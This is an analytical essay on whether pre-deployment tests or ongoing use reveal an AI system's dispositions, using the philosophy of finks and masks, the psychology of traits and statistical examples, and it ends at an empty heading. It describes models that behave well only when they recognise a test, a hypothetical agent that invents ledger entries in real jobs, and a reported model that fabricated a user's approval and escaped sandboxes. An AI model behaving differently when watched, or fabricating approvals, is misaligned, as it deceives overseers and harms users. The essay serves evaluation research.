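# Whether an AI system's dispositions can be known from pre-deployment evaluation or only through ongoing interaction

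## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system's dispositions are lasting features defined by what it would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A chatbot may be disposed to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe even if nobody ever asks it for one. Developers try to learn a system's dispositions through pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing its behaviour before release. After release, users and developers also learn about the system through ongoing interaction, which here means continued dealings with it in real use. The question is whether people can know a system's dispositions from pre-deployment evaluation or only through ongoing interaction.

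The question matters in practice for the decision to release a system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, says that its developers must be able to trust that their earlier tests carry over to the real world if they are to understand and control how a model behaves in deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, casts doubt on whether this trust is generally justified. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be.

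### Models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, piece by piece. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and it learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. Each connection has a strength, called its "weight". In the first stage of training, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake so that it does slightly better next time, and repeats this over a very large body of text. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes the network into an assistant with a certain manner and certain limits. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

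An engineer can, at least in principle, read the code of ordinary software to see what it will do in a case nobody has tried, but nobody can read a large model's weights this way. Researchers do examine the weights, with growing success, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Most evidence about what a model would do therefore comes from observing its behavior.

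A model's behavior depends on its prompt, the text it receives. In a commercial product, the user's message usually follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions written by the company offering the product and normally hidden from the user. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools, stores its notes and lets it retry failed actions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may finish a long task in one harness and never complete it in a simpler one. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and harness.

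### What happens between training and release

A model changes while people are testing it. Developers save copies, or "snapshots", at various points in training and also keep versions for special purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, lists tests on the final snapshots and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and gave outside evaluators access to different versions. Outside evaluators do not always see the model that the public gets. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR, an evaluation organisation, had tested an early version of the successor model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

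The tests fall into a few broad kinds. One is the fixed benchmark, a set list of tasks on which every model gets a score. One of Anthropic's benchmarks contains 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already published, and Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

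In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. The company Gray Swan holds public competitions in which participants hide instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an instruction in an email to forward the user's private messages. Gray Swan kept 1,804 of these attacks for reuse. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with fifteen. Anthropic also warns that a model can resist a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

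Simulated scenarios put the model in an invented situation. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program, and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

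Writing and running such scenarios by hand is slow, so developers now leave much of the work to automated auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, using a tool named Petri as its example. An auditor model invents a situation and plays the users and the tools, a target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 such sessions from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and the judge scored each on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery. Because the scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models, and much less to estimate how often a behaviour will occur in use.

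Some of these tests measure capabilities, which are dispositions to succeed at a task and vary with how demanding the task is. Others measure propensities, which are dispositions to attempt or choose something and vary with incentives and cues in the situation. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working document from early 2024, includes an example from the testing organisation Apollo Research: the older model GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got around its training showed that it could.

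The distinction between capabilities and propensities affects what a test can establish. One genuine success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows much less, because the tester may have given the model too little to work with. According to OpenAI, when the UK's AI Security Institute raised the amount of text that models could process in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing. Successes also need checking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the figure to about 6 after finding that the model had obtained some of its successes through shortcuts in the scoring. Tests establish even less about propensities, because a model that behaves well under one set of incentives may behave badly under another. Most of the dispute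 about evaluation and interaction is in effect about propensities, and OpenAI's playbook expressly leaves open how outside evaluators should test them.

### Five differences between evaluation and interaction

Evaluation and ongoing interaction differ in at least five respects, and an argument about one of them need not hold for the others.

The obvious difference between pre-deployment evaluation and ongoing interaction is timing. Before release, a developer can still retrain a model or withhold it. After release, other people depend on it, and a developer who has published the weights cannot recall them. But evidence is not worse just because it was gathered earlier.

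Testers mostly construct the situations in which they evaluate a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that developers across the industry generally select prompts that are difficult, severe or adversarial. This lets them study a dangerous situation without waiting for it to happen, but the test may miss the conditions of actual use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested six medical language models on clinical questions in English and in Hausa, a West African language. All six answered competently in English. In Hausa, a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) still followed the national guidelines, but the class of model that a poorly equipped clinic could run did not do so reliably. The English results were correct but did not reveal this difference. A model may also detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation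 awareness, and behave differently as a result.

People who want to know an AI system's dispositions also differ in whether they take part in exchanges with it or only observe. A user takes part by asking, objecting and rephrasing, and gets a response each time. Someone who reads a score or a log only observes. Both occur in testing and in use. A red-teamer takes part in a test, and OpenAI observes real use when it monitors all the tool-using work of its released model GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour.

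The length of an interaction matters because some behaviour may appear only late. A benchmark question ends after one answer, whereas a user may rely on the same assistant for months. Anthropic lists very long sessions among the blind spots of its automated audit, since it may take many turns to talk a model into something. Length is different from volume. A developer who samples a million short conversations has a lot of evidence, but none of it comes from a long interaction.

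Finally, learning about a system can change it. A developer who finds a fault before release can train it away, so the released model is not quite the one that failed. Feedback is more continuous after release, as users learn which phrasings work, products store memories of past conversations, and developers adjust the safeguards. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues in statistical terms that a benchmark score does not estimate behaviour in deployment, and that once users adapt to a system, the model helps produce the data used to judge it.

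Because these five respects vary independently, many common practices are neither pure evaluation nor pure interaction.

| Practice | When | Setting | Role of the knower | Length | What the findings can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Before release | Constructed | Observes | One task at a time | The model, through retraining |
| Tester who talks with a model for weeks | Before release | The tester's choice | Takes part | Weeks | The conversation, and the model through retraining |
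| Pilot use by the developer's staff | Before release | Real work | Staff take part, monitors observe | Up to release | The model and its safeguards |
| Audit that continues a recorded session | Before or after release | Real opening, simulated remainder | An auditor model takes part | One session | This model or the next |
| Monitoring of a released model | After release | Real | Observes | As long as the model is in service | Safeguards and later versions |
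| Ordinary use | After release | Real | Takes part | Minutes to years | The conversation, stored memories, the user's habits |

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its internal experts "spend significant time interacting" with each new model before launch to get a feel for how it behaves. Simon Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that its formal tests of one ChatGPT update had generally looked good, while some of these experts felt that something was slightly off. He thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the scores over the experts' impressions.

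Pilot use is even closer to real interaction. While its own staff were using Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's approval to delete something and fabricated a quotation from the user. This kind of behaviour, working around restrictions to finish a task, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that the company monitored. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a way to bring real interaction into testing. An auditor continues recordings of real, harmless coding sessions, which gives the test a more realistic beginning than any auditor could invent. Developers also release models in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations before releasing it to paying subscribers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

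### Four candidate answers

One answer is that testing before release is enough if the tests are good. When ChatGPT began to flatter its users and encourage their delusions in 2025, a former OpenAI tester pointed out in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run tests for flattery. On this view, every such failure is due to a missing test, which the developer can add next time. Better methods may also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replaying real past conversations using an unreleased model generally forecasts its behaviour better than traditional tests do.

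Others may hold that an AI system's dispositions can be known only through use. One reason, given in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026), is that well-known benchmarks examine a model offline, whereas the public interacts with a running system made up of a model, prompts, several languages, human reviewers and a place. That system does not fully exist until someone deploys it, so it cannot be tested earlier.

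Pre-deployment evaluation and ongoing interaction may also both be necessary because they give different kinds of knowledge. Tests show what a model does in dangerous situations that nobody wants to wait for, and use shows what it is like to work with and rely on. Developers already combine the two, but the combination might only give them more evidence of a single kind.

The most pessimistic answer is that neither pre-deployment evaluation nor ongoing interaction can show what matters most, such as what a capable system would do if the stakes were high and nobody could stop it. Anthropic concedes that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of audit sessions to characterise, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Ongoing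 interaction may not help either. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that people who talk with models at great length, and Anthropic staff who formally interview them, may each mistake one aspect of a model for the true one.

### How much knowledge is enough

The answers also depend on who is asking, since a user, a developer and a regulator need to know different things. A user mainly needs to know how the system handles their own tasks. A nurse who consults a model in Hausa needs to know whether this product answers clinical questions soundly in that language, but doesn't need to know how it would behave as a hacker's assistant. The nurse might be able to learn enough from a few weeks of careful use, checking the answers against clinical guidelines.

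A developer has to account for everyone's use of its model, including malicious users', before most of that use has taken place. Failures too rare for any single user to notice become important, because a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten thousand will occur a thousand times a day in a product with ten million daily conversations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, but how much is sufficient remains a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz says Anthropic makes the corresponding decisions on "vibes" once the data are in, though he grants that most of them turn out well.

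A regulator needs evidence that outsiders can inspect and compare across companies, which neither a user's familiarity with a system nor a developer's private confidence provides. Disclosure is beginning to move in this direction. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that sets out how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Regulators must also decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. The standard for adequate knowledge will therefore often have to be lower than proof for a regulator.

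## What a disposition is and when a test reveals it

Philosophers long thought they could define a disposition with a single conditional statement. On this simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) counts Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine among those who explicitly endorsed this analysis.

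The analysis is false, and the cases that refute it are also cases in which a test gives the wrong answer. If it were correct, behavioural tests would need little defence. A tester could find out whether a glass was fragile by striking it, and whether a model would give a password to a stranger posing as a technician by putting it in that position and watching. The tester would still have to choose which stimuli to try, but each trial would show whether the disposition it tested for was present.

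### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin's counterexample is a machine called the electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. An electro-fink attached to a dead wire senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would therefore conduct on contact, even though it is dead when nothing touches it. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead on contact. David Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that the reversed machine could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. In general, a fink creates or removes a disposition just when the conditions for showing it arise.

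A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its manifestation, the behaviour that would reveal it. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird 2008) illustrates the difference between a fink and a mask with a fire in a hearth, which is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot. If a heat detector sets off a sprinkler, the fire goes out and loses that disposition, so the sprinkler is a fink. If the detector instead drops fireproof steel plates around the hearth, the fire burns as fiercely as before but cannot spread, so the plates are a mask. Mark Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992) gives the usual textbook example of a mask, a fragile glass cup with packing inside that keeps it from deforming when struck. Alexander Bird calls masks antidotes, and *Teleological Dispositions* retells the case behind the name, in which a poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows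 it, but someone who swallows it and then takes the antidote survives.

Conversely, a mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. Johnston imagines a gold chalice that an angel has resolved to shatter if anyone drops it. The chalice would break if dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the angel would break it. Handfield and Bird's version is an iron cooking pot with a grenade strapped to it.

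A tester can therefore miss a disposition because it is masked or because a fink removes it. A tester can also report a disposition that was absent before the test, because of a mimic or a fink that creates the disposition. Both errors can happen with AI models. For example, a red-teamer might write the first half of a threatening letter, tell a model to finish it in the same voice, and log the result as a threat from the model. The red-teamer would have supplied most of the threat, much as the angel did most of the breaking.

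The case nearest to evaluation awareness is Johnston's "shy but powerfully intuitive chameleon". It is green in the dark, but it senses when somebody is about to look at it and instantly blushes red, so nobody ever sees it green. Johnston compares it to rhodopsin, a pigment in the human retina, which is crimson until light strikes it and then turns yellow and finally transparent. The light needed to see rhodopsin well therefore destroys its colour, but scientists know that it is crimson because they can view it in light too weak to bleach it. Similarly, a disposition that ordinary observation disturbs may still be observable by a gentler method.

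### Lewis's repair and its rivals

Lewis thought the simple analysis needed repair but did not have to be abandoned. His repair starts with a disposition's causal basis, the property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. In a glass this is presumably something about its microscopic structure. On his definition, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it now has an intrinsic property, one it has whatever its surroundings, that would join with the stimulus to cause the response if the stimulus came and the thing kept the property for long enough. Lewis also requires the property and the stimulus to be the complete cause as far as the thing's own properties go. Otherwise a glass that had only half of what it needed to break, and would gain the other half on impact, would already count as fragile.

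Lewis's main example is a fragile glass that belongs to a sorcerer. If anyone strikes it, the sorcerer will immediately cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass would survive a blow, but Lewis says it is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of every other glass off the production line and exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

If a sorcerer may be protecting a glass, its surviving a blow doesn't show that it isn't fragile, but we can still examine its structure or strike a duplicate that has no such protection. Duplicates of an AI model are easy to find because all running copies of the same version share the same weights. If one copy misbehaves while working for a customer, that is therefore evidence about the copy that passed the test, provided the two behaved differently because of their circumstances.

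Lewis's definition deals with finks but has trouble with masks. The packed cup keeps its structure throughout the blow and still does not break, so it fails his condition. Lewis thinks this is largely a matter of how we describe the disposition. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill those who swallow it and that antidotes mask this disposition, or that it is disposed to kill those who swallow it without an antidote. He prefers the second description, which writes the exception into the stimulus. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis in the same way. They hold that the packed cup is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on dispositions objects that Lewis cannot easily say this, because an unpacked duplicate of the cup surely is disposed to break when struck, and by his own principle the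 packed cup must have the same disposition.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. A packed cup still counts as fragile because it would break in most of the cases in which something might strike it, even if the packing protects it in a few. Their account also allows dispositions to come in degrees, which is useful for AI models because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, nobody knows how to count or weight the cases. This is a practical difficulty for anyone who builds a test suite, since every suite gives some kinds of case more weight than others.

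### Traits with many manifestations

All these analyses pair one stimulus with one response, and even fragility does not fit that pattern well. A fragile thing may shatter, crack or splinter when it is struck, twisted or shaken, and a fragile house of cards collapses. Philosophers call such dispositions multi-track. Ryle made the point about the mind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In a passage that *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) quotes, he describes intelligence in terms of dispositions whose exercises are "indefinitely heterogeneous", and complains that philosophers expect dispositions such as knowing and believing to have uniform exercises.

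Honesty also takes many forms. An honest accountant returns an overpayment, admits an error nobody else has noticed and refuses to sign a misleading report. These acts have little in common outwardly, and the list could go on indefinitely. An honest model would likewise have to admit ignorance, report its own failures and avoid inventing sources. A test made up entirely of factual questions covers one part of honesty and gives little evidence about the rest, even if a single lasting trait underlies all of it, which some psychologists doubt.

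### A model that recognises the test

A hypothetical agent balances company accounts. When it can't trace a missing sum, it sometimes makes up an entry so that the books agree. But if the company names look artificial and the amounts are suspiciously round, it classifies the job as a test and reports the discrepancy, so its evaluators see only honest reports.

We can describe this agent as disposed to make up entries, with the signs of a test masking that disposition. We can also describe it as having two narrower dispositions, one to report discrepancies in jobs that look like tests and another to make up entries in jobs that look real. On this second description, the evaluators correctly measured the disposition to report discrepancies, and their only mistake was to think they had measured a broader one.

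One objection to describing the artificial company names as a mask is that part of the mask would be inside the agent. The packing in Johnston's glass cup is separate from the cup. The company names are also separate from the agent, but they make a difference only because something in the agent's weights responds to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's own make-up can mask or fink its dispositions. Handfield and Bird deny that it can, at least where the interfering feature is relatively permanent. Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass so that one of its own properties will destroy its brittle structure on impact. Handfield and Bird conclude that this glass is not fragile. They also compare Joon, who cannot digest lactose and avoids discomfort by adding the enzyme lactase to milky drinks, with Jim, whose body makes its own lactase. Joon is lactose intolerant and takes an antidote,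 but nobody would call Jim lactose intolerant with a built-in antidote.

Choi makes the same point with examples that Kittle (2015) describes in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. If inner masks were possible, we would have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust, since it has the kind of structure that makes metals rust and only its own oxide layer prevents it. We would also have to say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky and that its ability to fly masks this disposition.

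These arguments have less force against the accounting agent than they seem to. Choi's own check for doubtful cases, as Handfield and Bird report it, is to ask whether some exact duplicate, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. Every duplicate of the enchanted glass carries the enchantment, and no blow would ever break it, so none clearly has the disposition to break. But a duplicate of the agent that is working on a real company's books does make up entries, because its inner mechanism depends on outside signs and the bad behaviour appears where those signs are missing. A defender of the narrower description can reply that the duplicate clearly has only the disposition to make up entries in jobs that look real. That is a fair reply, but the two sides then agree about everything the agent would do.

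The mask's permanence is also harder to judge in the agent than in the human cases. Handfield and Bird discuss Michael Fara's suggestion that someone who gets stomach-ache from lemons keeps that disposition after drinking milk, which briefly prevents the ache. An operation that permanently changed the person's digestion would remove the disposition. The agent's tendency to pick up signs of testing is as permanent as its weights, but its classification of a particular job as a test lasts only for that job. The mask therefore resembles the milk if it is the temporary classification, and the operation if it is the trained tendency.

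Randolph Clarke, by contrast, holds that inner finks and masks are possible. He imagines a strong man with an inner property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. He also recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders and then dropped the ball. He had the power to score, but his tendency to drop the ball masked it. Kittle tries to explain why this sounds reasonable and the falling bird does not. A phrase such as "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't identify a definite disposition until the circumstances are specified. A metal rod may break when a laboratory worker drops it at 20 degrees above absolute zero and survive the same drop in a kitchen, and both facts are true of the rod wherever it is. Dispositions also vary in strength. A player may count as able to score if he succeeds in 30% of attempts, and as prone to drop the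 ball if he does so in 20% of runs. For Kittle, opposed dispositions are absurd only if both are strong and their circumstances are the same or one set falls within the other.

On this view, the agent's honest reports don't contradict its made-up entries, because the circumstances differ. But the developer then has to specify the circumstances when describing the agent. The statement that it "reports discrepancies" is incomplete in Kittle's sense. Adding "in jobs that look like tests" completes the statement but leaves it of little use to a customer.

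Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, proposes a test for whether a hidden disposition is present. His example is a robot, Batfink, that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it but has a detachable device that disconnects the battery on contact. If Batfink lacked the disposition to electrocute people, it would have to gain that disposition when someone removed the device, and something it gained would have to account for this. But it gains only the absence of a device, and Tugby thinks an absence cannot give a thing the power to electrocute. He concludes that Batfink had the disposition all along. His test has two conditions that are together sufficient: the thing has a part that would ordinarily give it the disposition, and one can remove the interfering part without adding anything else. Aluminium fails the second condition, because it would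 stop forming its protective skin only if it were changed into another material.

The step about absences is open to dispute. Lewis declines to restrict causal bases to positive properties because, he says, everyone agrees that absences make some difference to what happens. He still accepts that a glass might have an inner fink to its own fragility, so he reaches a similar conclusion without Tugby's premise.

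For an AI model, the corresponding experiment would suppress whatever inside the network responds to signs of testing, leave the rest alone and see whether behaviour gets worse. Worse behaviour would be good evidence that the test had hidden a disposition. But it would be hard to show that nothing else had changed, because a network has no part that one can unscrew. The model may be more like aluminium than Batfink if it recognises tests using the same weights that it uses to understand the task.

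Even a successful experiment of this kind would not show which behaviour is the model's true one. Handfield and Bird raise what they call the privileging problem with the example of Saul, whose poor memory leads him to answer 456 when he adds 189 and 277. If he has one disposition to give the right answer, 466, and another to give the wrong one, we need a principle for deciding which disposition makes it true that he is following the rule for addition. Anyone who says that a test concealed a model's real character needs a similar principle. The best reason to give priority to the agent's conduct in real jobs is that it can do harm there. This is a good reason for a developer, but it comes from the developer's interests and reveals nothing further about the agent.

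So both descriptions support the forecast that the agent will make up entries for customers, but they suggest different remedies. Someone who thinks in terms of masks will try to suppress the model's recognition of tests, or present the temptation without the signs that usually precede it. If they think instead in terms of narrower dispositions, they will try to find out which circumstances matter and test the model in the ones it will meet.

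### Measuring what a system would do

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, develop the second approach into a general method. They treat capabilities and propensities as two kinds of disposition. Capabilities vary with a task's demands, and propensities vary with incentives. The two are independent in principle, so a model may be able to write malicious code without being inclined to, or the reverse. Following the philosophical literature, they hold that a disposition has a causal basis, that it comes in degrees, and that one can compare two systems' dispositions even if nobody has tested both in the same conditions.

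They express a disposition as a function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour in question, such as a correct answer or a harmful instruction. The letter π (pi) stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, and θ (theta) for the properties of the system that combine with them. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of the behaviour given this situation and this system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability changes. The resulting curve, or surface if several features vary at once, characterises the disposition. The evaluator does not need to know how the system works inside, just as a materials tester can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why glass breaks.

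The method has three steps. The tester proposes which features of the situation cause the behaviour to vary, then defines and measures those features independently of the system's performance, so that "difficult" does not simply mean "what the model gets wrong". Finally, the tester varies the features systematically, with repeated trials, and maps their effect on the probability of the behaviour. Before starting, the tester has to specify exactly which system is under test. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, and that measuring the glass differs from measuring the glass and box together.

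They argue that benchmark averages skip these steps. Suppose a model scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Nobody can tell from the score whether the failures came from large numbers, long chains of reasoning or something else. They compare this to someone with no theory of heat who tries to measure the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in several glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, then counting how many react. Five out of eight do, so the person records the temperature as 62.5%. The figure tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which objects happened to be available, and it gives no basis for judging hotter or colder drinks. They also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half dealt with phenomena whose definitions were disputed or missing, and that fewer than one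 in six used statistical tests to support their comparisons.

Adversarial testing fails for a different reason. A red-teamer who elicits a behaviour in a few extreme situations proves that it is possible but doesn't show whether it also occurs across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and so can't tell a disposition from a mimic, to use the older term.

Item response theory, a more elaborate statistical method, does not solve the problem either if testers apply it only to performance data. Its simplest form assigns each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of success at exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability is one unit higher. But the method estimates both numbers from the same table of successes and failures, so a question is difficult only in the sense that many systems failed it.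 Adding stronger systems to the comparison can shift every estimate, although a system's capability does not depend on which others took the test.

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their alternative with two small examples. For arithmetic, the tester varies the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Performance might decline gently as the numbers grow but collapse suddenly beyond a certain number of steps, a pattern far more informative than an average. For a propensity for honesty under pressure, the tester varies how strongly the user justifies a request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems and whether there are signs of monitoring, then records how often the model gives procedural advice that its developer has disallowed.

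This second example shows how difficult it is to turn a trait into a measurement. Giving forbidden advice is not the same as being dishonest, and a model that falsely denied knowing a dangerous recipe would do well on the measure. Ryle's point about heterogeneous exercises applies here. The behaviour v can stand for one manifestation of honesty, but a tester who wants to measure honesty as a whole needs many such functions and some reason to group them.

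The example also treats signs of monitoring as one more feature of the situation. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test then has a steep curve along that dimension. The tester doesn't need to decide whether the test masks a bad disposition or reveals a narrow good one, because the curve describes both. But the curve must include points at which the model sees no sign of a test, and those are hard to produce in a test. Where testers cannot safely or ethically create the relevant situation, Voudouris and colleagues suggest extrapolating from safe ones, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. This works if behaviour changes gradually. If a model's behaviour changes abruptly once it stops suspecting a test, measurements taken while it still suspects one will give little warning of how it behaves afterwards.

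Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory specifies which features of a situation matter for the dispositions of AI systems, whereas physicists know that fragility depends mainly on the force of a blow. Nobody yet knows what makes a mathematical problem difficult for a language model or which cues most strongly bring about deception. They regard developing such a theory as the central task for their field and don't consider its absence a flaw in the framework. They point out that thermometers improved while scientists still held false theories of heat. For now, testers can vary only the features that somebody has thought of. Use after release will probably vary others by accident, which can suggest hypotheses to test properly in a laboratory.

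### One disposition, two error rates

A model's measured error rate can depend heavily on a single feature of the situations it faces, such as whether they look like tests. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 0.5% of situations that look like tests and in 5% of all others. If 95% of the items in a developer's evaluation look like tests, the expected error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.725%. If only 10% of situations look like tests after release, the expected rate is 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 5%, or 4.55%. That is more than six times the rate the developer reported, although the model has not changed and the developer counted correctly. The model has one disposition, meaning one function from situations to probabilities, and the two rates are averages of that function with different weights.

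The suite's average cannot distinguish this model from others that would behave very differently in use.

| Invented model | Errors when the situation looks like a test | Errors otherwise | Rate in the suite | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to tests | 0.5% | 5% | 0.725% | 4.55% |
| Insensitive, same score | 0.725% | 0.725% | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Insensitive, worse score | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

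A developer who compared only the suite scores would choose the sensitive model and release the product that makes more than four times as many errors. A larger suite with the same mix of items would only estimate the 0.725% figure more precisely.

Separate reporting would help. In a suite of 10,000 items, the sensitive model would make about 48 errors on the 9,500 items that look like tests and 25 on the other 500. Anyone could use those counts to estimate both underlying error rates and combine them in the proportions expected in use, which gives roughly the right forecast. But the example assumes that the developer suspects that looking like a test makes a difference, and so has a reason to split the results. It also assumes that the model takes the 500 other items for real use. If it recognises them as tests too, it will make about 2 or 3 errors on them instead of 25, and the developer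 will conclude that the model behaves the same everywhere.

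## Behaviour that changes with context, and which system the disposition belongs to

Good behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in another, as psychologists found in people long before language models existed. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out, such as by having them mark their own tests with the answer key in front of them. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reports that honesty in one kind of situation predicted little about honesty in another, with an average correlation of 0.23 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But children were consistent when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key on one test had a correlation of 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test six months later.

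Walter Mischel found much the same in research on other traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968) he concluded that the correlation between a measured trait and behaviour in a particular situation seldom exceeded 0.30. At that level, the trait accounts for 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in behaviour. The philosopher John Doris drew on this research in *Lack of Character* (2002) to defend situationism, the view that most people lack broad traits such as honesty or courage and have at most local ones. For example, someone may be reliably brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but panic in a fire.

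If situationism is true of an AI model, tests reveal only how it behaves in situations like the tests. Ongoing interaction has the same limit, since it reveals only how the model behaves in the situations its users happen to create.

### Averages and if-then patterns

Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that single acts depend too much on chance to measure a trait well. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day. Correlations between one day and another were mostly below 0.30, but correlations between averages over about two weeks were often above 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, explains the improvement. If comparable tests have an average correlation of r with one another, an average over k of them has the following correlation with an average over another k:

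kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If individual tests correlate at 0.23 on average, as Hartshorne and May found, two sets of ten tests would correlate at about 0.75. Their results are therefore compatible with stable differences in how honest children are on average.

An average is a much weaker guide to a single act. On the same assumptions, a child's average over ten tests would correlate at only about 0.42 with behaviour on one new test, and no number of tests could raise the correlation above 0.48. Averages are therefore more useful to a developer who worries about rudeness across millions of conversations than to one who worries about a single disastrous act.

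Mischel and Philip Peake pointed out in 1982 that averaging over occasions is different from averaging over situations. They studied conscientiousness among college students and averaged each student's behaviour over repeated occasions. Earlier and later behaviour in the same situation correlated at 0.65, but behaviour in different situations correlated at only 0.13. A student who always came to class on time might still keep untidy notes. Similarly, an evaluator who runs one scenario a thousand times gets a precise estimate for that scenario but learns little about behaviour in others.

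Mischel later argued that the variation itself is stable. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he studied children at a summer camp for six weeks, averaging 167 hours of observation per child. Observers recorded how each child responded to situations such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive on average even if one lashed out mainly at adults and the other mainly at children. The researchers split the occasions into two halves and compared each child's pattern across them. For verbal aggression, the average correlation was 0.47. Mischel and Shoda concluded in 1995 that people have stable if-then patterns, meaning that a person tends to respond in a particular way if a particular situation arises. The function p(v | π, θ) expresses the same idea in probabilities. On this view, an agent can have a stable disposition and still behave very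 differently in different situations.

### Self-descriptions and prompted personas

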